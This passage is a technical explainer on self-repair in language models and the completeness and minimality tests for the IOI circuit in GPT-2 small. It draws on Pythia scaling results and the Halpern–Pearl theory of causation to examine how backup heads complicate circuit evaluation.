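D is the direct contribution the heads made before they were removed, and H is the actual fall in the logit difference. R is the relief from weaker copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression and 0.51 from other components. Normalisation supplied most of the remaining 0.14.

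Gupta and colleagues adjusted the knockout for the Pythia models so that each model lost a similar direct contribution. They then repeated it while holding the main backup heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond. In a third run, they held the copy-suppression heads fixed as well.

| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed (D) | Actual fall (H) | Fall with backups held | Fall with both held | Share of D repaired |
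|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 32% |

The last column is calculated from D and H. The three smaller models slightly overcorrected, while the three larger ones repaired between a third and a half of the damage. One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

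Backup heads still matter in the largest model, where preventing them from responding raised the loss by 0.30 logits. But the net response of all its remaining heads, apart from the copy-suppression heads, was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel when many heads respond. It took one head to cover 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 in the largest.

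This is good evidence that backup heads are not unique to GPT-2 small, but weaker evidence that repair generally declines with model size. The error estimates cover variation between prompts, not between separately trained models. The analysis also treats exactly two heads in every model as copy-suppression heads. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, the backup term would include some of the effect of reduced suppression.

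### Sudden takeover or gradual response

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. A knockout cannot test this, because it compares only two states, present and absent. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* weakens the signal in steps instead. The experiment moves a component's activation gradually from its normal value towards its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. The variable λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. If E is a later component's contribution to the correct answer, the proposed law is

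E(λ) = own + γλ

with a constant own and a slope γ. A negative slope means that the later component helps more as the original signal weakens.

In the experiment, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B had to judge statements true or false. Of 81 later units, such as single neurons, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The data showed no sign of a threshold at which units switched on. A gentle curve predicted the intermediate steps better than a straight line, so the data do not establish that the relationship is linear.

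The same test on the IOI task in GPT-2 small altered name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and tracked the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest, at −0.89, and the backup heads' slopes were much smaller:

| Backup head | Slope γ | Clear response? |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | Yes |
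| 10.10 | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | −0.004 | No |

Of the four heads that Wang and colleagues describe as most similar to name movers, 9.0 cannot respond to the knockout, 10.1 and 10.6 show no clear response, and 10.10 shows a very small one. These heads look more like minor parallel contributors than dormant backups. The clearest responses come from 11.2 and 10.2, which copy the wrong name or both names in the intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since removing the name movers raised the effect of 10.2 but barely changed that of 10.10.

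*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that self-repair is the release of an influence already present in the intact model. Dormant backups are still possible under this account. In the intact model (λ = 1), a component contributes own + γ, which is zero if the two terms cancel. Ablating such a component alone would reveal nothing, but it would start to help as soon as the signal weakened.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the four newer models, far less than the roughly 30% that Rushing and Nanda report. The interventions differ, though. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the final vector, but moving an activation towards its value for the opposite answer doesn't necessarily do so.

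### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. A network that keeps important information in several places loses less when this happens, so training with dropout could lead to redundancy.

But DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, and McGrath and colleagues consider the hypothesis disproved. Their experiment alone leaves some room for doubt, because it used a different task and removed whole layers. The Pythia results are a closer match, because Gupta and colleagues found backup responses on the IOI task itself in all six models, which were also trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for backup heads.

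Dropout could still make backup heads stronger. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2 small, but Pythia also differs in using separate matrices to read tokens in and to produce logits. None of these studies compared two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, which would be a proper test.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, and that this "natural dropout" would favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

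Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads may arise without any pressure towards robustness. On their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer refines a draft answer that it receives as input. Several heads could then be able to move a name, and the earliest would normally do so and leave a signal that the name has been moved. If a knockout removed that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would move the name instead. In support, they report that the backup name movers move names on general text, and that they begin to do so in the IOI task when given the input that the name movers normally receive.

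The hypothesis does not fit every head. Rushing and Nanda note that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, though they call this anecdotal. The S-inhibition heads are also hard to explain as successive improvements to a draft answer, because they steer the attention of the name movers.

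## The completeness test and its companion, minimality

Faithfulness alone would favour the 13-head circuit, which leaves out every backup head, over the 26-head one. Wang and colleagues therefore needed a stricter criterion. Informally, they call a circuit complete if it contains all the nodes that the model uses to perform the task. Their formal version is:

For every subset K of the circuit C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small.

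This quantity is the incompleteness score for K. C \ K is the circuit without the components in K, and M \ K is the full model without them. Researchers measure F(M \ K) by knocking out only K, and F(C \ K) by also knocking out everything outside the circuit. A complete circuit has to match the model both when the two are intact and when they lose the same components.

### What each choice of K compares

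A matched knockout removes head 9.9 from both the circuit and the model. The only remaining difference is that the components outside the circuit are working in the model but not in the circuit, so any gap between the two must come from those components. If we removed 9.9 only from the circuit, the gap could be due to losing 9.9, and we would learn nothing about what the circuit lacks.

When K is empty, nothing is removed and the score is the faithfulness gap, |F(C) − F(M)|. Every complete circuit is therefore faithful, but faithfulness covers only one of the many comparisons that completeness requires.

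At the other extreme, K is the whole circuit. C \ K is then empty, so every head in the model outputs its average. On the IOI task this should give a logit difference close to zero, because the averages carry no information about which name occurs twice. M \ K is the model with the circuit removed. If this model still gives the correct name the higher logit, components outside the circuit can do the task without it. Some later work uses this comparison alone as a test of completeness.

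K never includes components from outside C. The circuit is already run with those components knocked out, so adding them to K would change only the model. This restriction creates a blind spot in the test.

The criterion also sets no threshold for "small". In practice, Wang and colleagues compare the scores with F(M), the full model's logit difference.

### Two branches and an OR gate

To show why faithfulness is not enough, Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that share no components. Each is serial, so it works only if all of its components do. The model runs them in parallel and applies an OR to their results. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but Wang and colleagues want an explanation to include both because the model uses both.

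C₁ alone fails the completeness criterion. Knocking out K = C₁ leaves the circuit empty and unable to do the task, while the model still has C₂ and does the task as well as before.

The OR gate F = 4·max(a, b) puts numbers on this, with a standing for C₁ and b for C₂. For the circuit C = {a}, there are only two possible choices of K:

| K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
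| ∅ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| {a} | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The score rises from zero to the full size of the behaviour. If b were a weaker backup that could supply only 70% of the effect, the score for K = {a} would be 2.8, so the score also measures how much of the effect the missing branch can supply.

Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules. They expect redundancy to be more common when researchers study a narrow task or a small part of the training distribution, presumably because components that do different jobs on other text can do the same job there.

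It is possible to state exactly what the matched knockout adds to faithfulness. Let R be all the components outside C, and recall that the cross-interaction xINT is the damage from removing two sets together minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. It follows from the definitions that

F(M \ K) − F(C \ K) = [F(M) − F(C)] + xINT(K, R)

The gap after removing K is the original gap plus the interaction between K and the rest of the model. The same one-component circuit C = {a} gives these results for the three basic gates:

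| Gate | Gap for K = ∅ | xINT | Gap for K = {a} |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Adder | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Faithfulness tests already detect a missing input to an adder or an AND gate. Removing the other input, *a*, from both the model and the circuit leaves the gap between them unchanged for the adder. It closes the gap for the AND gate, because neither the model nor the circuit can then produce the behaviour. The OR gate is the only one of the three where this matched knockout finds an omission that faithfulness tests miss.

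### A third branch behind the other two

The criterion covers every K, not just single components. Extending the two-branch example to three branches shows why, though this illustration is not from Wang and colleagues. Let F = 4·max(a, b, c), and suppose researchers have found two of the three branches, so C = {a, b}.

| K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
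| {a} | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| {b} | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Only removing both listed branches reveals that the circuit is missing c, because the circuit can still produce the full effect if either one remains.

This makes the test harder to pass as a circuit improves, but also harder to carry out. If a circuit lists ten of eleven equivalent branches, each a single component, only one subset in 1,024 reveals the eleventh. Picking subsets at random would probably take hundreds of attempts to find it. Building up K one component at a time would work no better at first, because the score would stay at zero until K included all ten listed branches.

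The 26-head IOI circuit has 67,108,864 subsets, too many for Wang and colleagues to test, so they sampled them. One of their methods was to remove a whole class of heads at once. This is a sensible way to look for a missing branch if the redundant heads belong to the same class.

### Missing parts that cancel

Trying every K would still not guarantee that a circuit contains everything the model uses. Consider another made-up model, with F = 3a + 2p − 2n. Component p helps with the task, component n works against it, and each has two thirds as much influence as a. Take the circuit C = {a}:

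| K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {a} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the only permitted choices of *K*, and the circuit passes both perfectly. The missing components cancel each other, so there is no faithfulness gap. They also don't interact with *a*, so the matched knockout produces no gap either.

Adding p to the circuit would make it look worse. The circuit C = {a, p} has F(C) = 5, which gives it a gap of 2 for every K, even though it contains more of the components the model uses. Researchers who saw the score rise after adding p might well remove it.

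Letting K include components outside the circuit would help. With C = {a} and K = {n}, F is 3 for the circuit and 5 for the model, and the gap of 2 reveals the omission. When C is faithful, this amounts to knocking out the outside components one at a time, which takes little compute. The IOI circuit would need one run for each of the 118 heads outside it. These single knockouts would find p and n but miss an unlisted OR branch, so they would supplement the matched knockout but could not replace it.

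The effects of an omission can also cancel across prompts, because F is an average. Suppose a missing component adds 2 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest, regardless of which other components are knocked out. It has no effect on F(M \ K) for any K. Computing the gap on each prompt and then averaging the absolute values would give 2 instead of 0.

### Minimality

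Completeness has an obvious loophole. The full model is a complete circuit, since C = M gives a score of 0 for every K. Wang and colleagues close this loophole with a companion criterion, minimality. For every component v in C, there must be some set K of other circuit components for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. This is the minimality score. It measures how much difference v makes to the circuit once K is gone.

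The formula comes from the caption to Wang and colleagues' plot of their scores. The main text instead has |F(C \ {v}) − F(C \ K)|, which must be a misprint. In their two-circuit example, the misprinted version would compare a circuit that has lost part of C₁ with one that has lost all of C₂. Both still work, so the score would be 0 and the example would fail. A useless component v could also get a high score if K were chosen to destroy the behaviour, because v would be credited with the difference.

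With the correct formula, both branches of an OR gate pass the minimality test. If F = 4·max(a, b) and C = {a, b}, removing a alone changes nothing, so K = ∅ gives a score of 0. But with K = {b}, removing a once b is gone takes F from 4 to 0, and the score is 4. The same argument works for b with K = {a}. In the serial version, setting K = C₂ leaves C₁ as the only working branch, so removing any component v of C₁ breaks it.

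Adding a component z that never affects F gives a simple comparison of the three criteria:

| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | Yes | No | Yes |
| {a, b} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {a, b, z} | Yes | Yes | No |

Completeness requires a small score for every K, while minimality requires a large score for at least one K per component v. A limited search can therefore show that a circuit is incomplete by finding one K with a large gap, but it cannot prove that the circuit is complete. For minimality, one K with a large score is enough to justify keeping v. Proving that v is unnecessary would mean checking every K, which for one head in a 26-head circuit is over 33 million sets.

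An incomplete search therefore makes a circuit more likely to pass the completeness test and less likely to pass the minimality test. Researchers who want their circuit to pass have a reason to search carefully only in the minimality test. In that test, they can also pick a different K for each component. For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's own class as K.

Minimality scores depend only on the circuit, so they can overstate how much a component matters in the model. In the three-branch example with C = {a, b}, component a scores 4 when K = {b}. In the full model, removing a after b would change nothing, because c remains.

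### Minimal does not have to mean smallest

Other researchers use "minimal" in ways that would exclude one branch of an OR gate. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four definitions. They work with vision models and use formal verification to prove that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs, but the definitions apply to any yes-or-no standard of faithfulness:

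- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components makes it unfaithful.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer components.

For the OR gate, {a, b} fails all four definitions and {a} passes all four. This is reasonable if the aim is to find a small circuit that can do the job, but the definitions pick out the wrong circuit if the aim is to describe everything in the model that does the job. For example, a greedy search that starts with the full model and deletes any component the circuit can do without will delete whichever of a and b it considers first and keep the other.

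Hadad and colleagues also show that testing the removal of one component at a time can leave unnecessary components in a circuit. In their toy example, one component carries the bit x₂ and two others each carry the bit x₁. The circuit XORs all three, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output is x₂. Removing any one component makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct. The three-component circuit is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

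Wang and colleagues' criterion would also keep such pairs. In the model F = 3a + 2p − 2n, the circuit {a, p, n} is complete because it is the whole model, and minimal because removing any one component changes F by at least 2. But the circuit {a} is also faithful, complete and minimal. More than one circuit can therefore meet all three criteria, even when researchers can check every K.

A component also has to affect F to count. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model, in which a feature in layer 3 helps to continue numbered lists. A published circuit for this behaviour included the feature but nothing that fed into it. Mueller found a chain of earlier features by measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the output. These earlier features detect numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Completeness and minimality both depend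 on F, so a circuit could pass both tests and still leave unexplained how its main components get their inputs.

### The Halpern–Pearl account of causation

Testing v after removing K closely resembles a method from the theory of causation. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) starts from the same problem that OR gates raise. Two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The fire is again overdetermined, because it depends on neither match alone, yet both seem to be causes.

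They solve this by letting us change other facts before testing for dependence, and they call such a change a structural contingency. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would depend on the first match, so the first match counts as a cause. This is the minimality test with K = {b}. The same reasoning applies to the second match.

More precisely, an event X is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

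1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a way of setting some other variables W such that changing X would then prevent the outcome. With X unchanged, the outcome must still occur when any of the variables in W take their new values, even if any of the remaining variables are put back to their actual values.
3. No part of X would be enough by itself.

Halpern and Pearl call the last condition minimality, but it has a different purpose from Wang and colleagues' criterion. Halpern and Pearl's condition stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as a cause of the fire.

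*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes these definitions as by far the most influential accounts of what causes a particular event, but also counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. The definitions are still useful here because they show what the minimality score leaves out.

### Backups under the two tests

The second half of condition 2, which has no counterpart in the minimality test, matters when there is a backup. Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle's breaking would depend on Billy's throw, so his throw passes the dependence test. But his rock never actually hit the bottle. If we put that fact back while keeping Suzy's throw out, the bottle stays whole even though Billy threw, so his throw fails the condition and is not a cause.

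A dormant backup head is in Billy's position, and it passes Wang and colleagues' minimality test because it makes a difference when K contains the name movers. The test does not depend on whether the head was doing anything before the knockout. Completeness can even require a circuit to include it. This fits Wang and colleagues' aim of finding the heads that take over, but not their informal definition, since the intact model does not use a dormant backup. A high minimality score shows only that a head can contribute after some knockout, not that it normally does.

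The Halpern–Pearl analysis can exclude Billy only because it has a separate variable for whether his rock hits the bottle. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) points out that a simpler model with only the two throws and the bottle has the same structure as the forest fire and cannot distinguish Billy from Suzy. Completeness and minimality scores have the same limitation. They use only the values of F after various knockouts, and those values can be identical for a parallel branch and a dormant backup. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what the components output in the intact model.

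Halpern also changes the definition so that we may hold the other variables only at their actual values, not at counterfactual ones. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because the bottle survives if we remove her throw while holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. Path patching similarly freezes the other heads at their normal outputs.

In an OR gate, though, the revised definition no longer treats either branch as a cause on its own, only as part of a cause made up of both. Halpern sees merit in both approaches. It is natural to call each match a cause of the fire, but the revised definition can distinguish a fire that needed only one match from one that needed two.

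The minimality score cannot make this distinction. Component a scores 4 in both the AND gate F = 4ab and the OR gate F = 4·max(a, b), but the K that produces this score is ∅ for the AND gate and {b} for the OR gate. *Responsibility and blame* quantifies this kind of difference. It defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. In an 11–0 vote, five people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. By the same formula, responsibility is 1 for a component of an AND gate, 1/2 for a branch of a two-way OR gate and 1/3 for a branch of a three-way one. Reporting the size of the smallest effective K alongside each minimality score would provide the same information about a circuit.

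### Contributions that full knockouts cannot reveal

The minimality test is in one respect safer than the original Halpern–Pearl definition of 2001, because K can only remove components. In an example from Halpern, a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another. In the case he considers, A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. The original definition made A's loading a cause of death, because it allowed for a case in which B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version, described above, corrected this. No knockout can lead to this mistake, because removing components does not make B fire.

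But removing components completely can also hide a contribution. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a poisoning in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full lethal dose. The earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions count Jane's dose as a cause of Bob's death. Halpern's revised definition does not, unless Julie's only alternative in the model was to give half a dose.

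A neural network could contain a similar arrangement. Suppose that F is 4 whenever 0.5a + b is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. If every component is either fully present or fully absent, F depends only on b, so component a has a minimality score of 0 for every K and the circuit {b} is complete. Yet if b fell to half strength, F would be 4 with a and 0 without it. Researchers could detect this dependence on a by weakening b in steps, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* does with the name movers.

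Dyrkolbotn would count *a* as a contributor. On his view, something that could have made a difference should count as a cause unless there is independent evidence that it was blocked, such as the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. There is no such evidence against Jane, whose poison was in Bob's body along with Julie's.

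## What the test found in the indirect object identification circuit

The circuit has 26 heads, so it has 2^26 subsets, or about 67 million. Testing each subset requires two averages over many prompts, one for the circuit and one for the model. At one second per subset, the full completeness check would take more than two years on a single machine, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample.

Researchers can check every subset only when a circuit is much smaller. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that makes a behaviour depend on fewer connections between components. The researchers tested all 5,952 subsets of 19 of the resulting circuits, each of which had at most 13 connections. They were looking for smaller faithful circuits rather than making matched knockouts, and the extra training changes the model. Comparable circuits from models without this training had at least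 68 connections, with a median of 416, so anyone studying such a model will usually have to sample subsets.

### Three ways of choosing K

Wang and colleagues chose the set K of heads to remove in three ways:

- **Random subsets.** They drew ten subsets uniformly at random. Each head then has an even chance of being in K, so a typical K contains about 13 of the 26 heads.
- **Whole classes.** They removed one class at a time, such as the name movers. A circuit that has lost a key class should do badly, but the model might still do well if it has other heads that can fill in.
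- **Greedy search.** They built K one head at a time, aiming to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

In the paper's plot, each K is a point with F(C \ K) on the horizontal axis and F(M \ K) on the vertical axis. The point lies on the line y = x if the circuit and the model have the same logit difference after the knockout. Otherwise, its vertical distance from the line is the incompleteness score. The faithfulness figures in the main text put the point for K = ∅ at (3.10, 3.56), slightly above the line.

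The position of a point also tells us which kind of disagreement we are looking at:

| Position of the point | Meaning |
|---|---|
| On the line, far from the origin | Circuit and model both still do the task |
| On the line, near the origin | Neither can do the task |
| Above the line | The model does better, so the heads outside the circuit help on balance |
| Below the line | The circuit does better, so the heads outside the circuit do harm on balance |

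A point near the origin is only weak evidence of completeness. If K includes heads that every pathway depends on, the knockout breaks both the circuit and the model, so both score near zero even if the circuit is missing a branch.

### Small gaps, then very large ones

All the random subsets and all the classes gave small incompleteness scores, so the circuit looked complete. The greedy search then found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues therefore say that their circuit fails the most challenging tests.

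They list four of the greedy sets:

| Heads in K | Classes they come from |
|---|---|
| 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5, 2.2 | Two name movers, two induction heads, one previous token head |
| 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | One name mover, both negative name movers, one S-inhibition head, one induction head, one previous token head |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | One negative name mover, one induction head, both previous token heads |
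| 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | One name mover, both negative name movers, one backup, one duplicate token head, one induction head, one previous token head |

A large gap after removing all the name movers would have suggested that the circuit was missing another head that copies names. The sets above are harder to interpret because they damage several steps of the algorithm at once. The model could be replacing one or several of the lost heads, and some heads in K may have nothing to do with the gap. Putting the heads back one at a time would show which ones matter. Wang and colleagues left these sets to future work.

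None of the four sets contains all three name movers, since head 10.0 is missing from every set. The third set contains no name movers or backups, so the circuit keeps all its heads for copying the correct name. If this set also has a large score, the gap must come from something other than the copying heads. Each set includes at least one induction head and one previous token head, so the model may have ways of detecting the repeated name that the circuit leaves out. But four sets are too few to establish this, and a greedy search would tend to pick these heads anyway if removing them has a large effect.

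### The 13-head circuit

The naive 13-head circuit, which has no backup or negative name movers, shows that the two easier kinds of test are still worth running. With nothing removed, its gap from the model is 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's gap of 0.46.

The naive circuit loses this advantage as soon as Wang and colleagues start knocking heads out. When they remove random subsets or whole classes of heads, the model's logit difference is often much higher than the naive circuit's. We would expect this because the naive circuit lacks the backup heads. Removing the three name movers leaves it with no heads for copying the answer, while the full model loses only about 5% of its logit difference.

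Greedy search, however, finds similarly large gaps in both circuits. Adding 13 heads therefore made the circuit much more robust to the knockouts researchers would think of first, but did not improve its worst known score. The naive circuit has only 8,192 subsets, so researchers could score them all and see how close the greedy search came to the true maximum. That would also give some idea of how far to trust the search on the larger circuit.

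### Why ten random subsets are not enough

The random subsets revealed omissions in the naive circuit but not in the 26-head one. The larger circuit may be nearly complete, but it also includes more redundant heads, which alone makes random subsets less likely to reveal an omission.

Suppose the heads that copy the name form a strict OR gate. As in the three-branch example, a missing branch then shows up only if K contains every branch that the circuit lists. A random K contains any given head with probability 1/2, so it contains all n listed branches with probability 1/2^n. The chance that at least one of ten random subsets does so is

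1 − (1 − 1/2^n)^10

The naive circuit lists three branches, the name movers. The 26-head circuit lists eleven if we count all eight backups as branches.

| Listed branches | Chance for one random K | Chance for at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 74% |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 0.5% |

With eleven branches, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 1,420 random subsets for an even chance that at least one removed every branch, and about 6,100 for a 95% chance. Small scores on ten subsets are therefore almost no evidence about whether a twelfth branch exists.

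These figures still overstate how well random sampling works, because K must also leave enough of the earlier heads in place for the missing branch to work. If the model needed all four S-inhibition heads, a random K would have to contain the three name movers and none of those four, which has a probability of 1 in 128. The chance of drawing such a K at least once in ten attempts is 7.5%, compared with 74% before. The actual chance is between the two, since the circuit can still do part of the task with a single S-inhibition head.

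Most of the real heads, however, can supply only part of the effect, and some of the backups hardly respond when the name movers are removed, so the heads do not form a strict OR gate. Removing several of the eleven listed heads may therefore be enough to produce a visible gap. The calculation is a worst case for random sampling, but the completeness test was designed for that case.

Removing whole classes does not solve the problem here, because the name movers and the backups are separate classes. When K is either class, the other remains, and in a strict OR gate it would hide a twelfth branch. Wang and colleagues would have had to remove both classes together to expose that branch.

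### The greedy search step by step

The appendix sets out the greedy search as follows:

1. Start with K empty.
2. Pick k heads at random from the circuit heads that are not yet in K.
3. For each of these candidates v, compute |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.
4. Add the candidate with the largest value to K.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Wang and colleagues used k = 10 for the 26-head circuit and k = 5 for the naive one, so the first step considers 38% of the heads in both cases. Each run differs because the candidates are random, so they ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores among all intermediate and final versions of K.

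The formula in step 3 does not match the description in the main text. It measures how much the circuit's score changes when v is removed, which is the minimality score, and does not include the full model. A search for large incompleteness scores should choose the v that maximises |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(M \ (K ∪ {v}))|. Niels and Iván's critique of the three criteria, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, like the main text, describes the search as maximising the incompleteness score. The printed formula may be a mistake.

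If Wang and colleagues did run the printed version, it would have been poorly suited to finding missing OR branches. A made-up example shows why. Let F = 4·s·max(a, b, c), where s is an earlier component that all three branches need, and suppose the circuit C = {s, a, b} is missing c. These are the values for the first step if every component is a candidate:

| First component removed | Change in the circuit's score (printed rule) | Incompleteness score (intended rule) |
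|---|---|---|
| s | 4 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |

The printed rule picks s because removing it destroys the circuit's behaviour. Removing s also destroys the behaviour in the full model, so F(C \ K) and F(M \ K) both stay at 0 whatever else the search adds to K, and the search never finds c.

The intended rule has a three-way tie between a, b and s. If it breaks ties at random, it picks a or b first two thirds of the time. If it picks a, removing b next gives a gap of 4, while removing s gives a gap of 0, so it picks b and exposes the missing branch. It fails only if it picks s first.

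Sampling candidates at random helps the printed rule somewhat, because it can only pick from the sampled components. With k = 10, any particular head in the 26-head circuit has a 62% chance of being left out of the first step's sample. But the rule would still favour shared components whenever they were sampled.

The large scores still stand, because a K with a gap of 3.09 is a counterexample to completeness no matter how it was found, and Wang and colleagues did use the incompleteness score to decide which sets to keep. But the formula affects what the search may have missed. The true maximum is at least 3.09 and could be higher, particularly if the search was maximising something else. For the same reason, the similar maxima for the two circuits do not show that the circuits are equally incomplete.

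### Minimality scores

For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues found a K after which removing that head changes the circuit's score. These are some of the most informative cases, where "before" is F(C \ K) and "after" is F once v has been removed as well:

| Head v | K, removed first | Before | After | Score as a share of F(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
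| 10.0 (name mover) | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | 10% |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 10.10 (backup) | All three name movers | 2.11 | 1.88 | 6% |
| 11.2 (backup) | The name movers, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 12% |
| 0.1 (duplicate token) | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 5.8 (induction) | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
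| 11.9 (backup) | Other name movers and backups, negative name movers | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Removing all three name movers lowers the circuit's logit difference by only 0.51, from 2.62 to 2.11. Then removing six of the backups lowers it by another 1.30, to 0.81. The order of removal affects these scores, because the loss from removing the last heads includes everything they had taken over from the others. The larger loss for the backups therefore doesn't show that they contribute most in the intact circuit.

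Head 9.6 passes the minimality test even though removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 *raises* the logit difference by 0.20. The minimality score is an absolute value, so a head can pass whether it raises or lowers the logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also saw the logit difference rise when they noised 9.6 in the full model. The minimality result shows that 9.6 affects the circuit's output, but it doesn't support the claim that the head's role is to supply the correct name.

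Showing the effects of induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 required a K from outside their own class, consisting of the two negative name movers, which had been reducing the logit difference. With those two knocked out, removing 5.8 lowers the logit difference by 0.24 and removing 5.9 lowers it by 0.74.

Backup heads 11.9 and 9.0 have the smallest effects on the list, at 0.04 each, or about 1% of F(M). Wang and colleagues call all the effects nontrivial but set no threshold in advance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes a minimality test that adds a randomly chosen path to the circuit and knocks out a random connection on that path. Repeating this 10,000 times for the IOI circuit gives a distribution of effects for random connections, which researchers can compare with the effects of the circuit's own connections. For the heads near 1%, this kind of comparison would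 be more persuasive than the score alone.

Niels and Iván point out that the result also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. In their example, one component does the task, and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing either of those two ruins the output, so both pass the minimality test. If the pair is treated as a single component, removing it changes nothing, so it fails. They argue that researchers should test removing groups as well as single components. Wang and colleagues showed that each of the 26 heads matters after some knockout, but they did not show this for every group of heads.

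### The mismatch in the circuit's own score

The first row of the table starts from F(C) = 2.62, which conflicts with the 3.10 implied by the faithfulness result. Only the score for head 9.9 depends directly on this starting value. If F(C) were 3.10, removing 9.9 would lower F by 0.84 rather than 0.36.

The difference matters more for completeness. If removing the name movers lowers the model's logit difference by 5%, it falls to about 3.38. The circuit's value in the table after the same knockout is 2.11, so the incompleteness score would be 1.27, or 36% of F(M). This seems inconsistent with the statement that all the scores for whole classes were small, so the table and the completeness plot may come from different versions of the experiment.

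The work seems to have gone through several versions. In the abstract on the ICLR 2023 conference page for Wang and colleagues' paper, the circuit has 28 heads instead of 26. *Easy Transformer*, the code released by Redwood Research, where the work was done, has separate notebooks for completeness and minimality, so a change to one may not have been carried over to the other.

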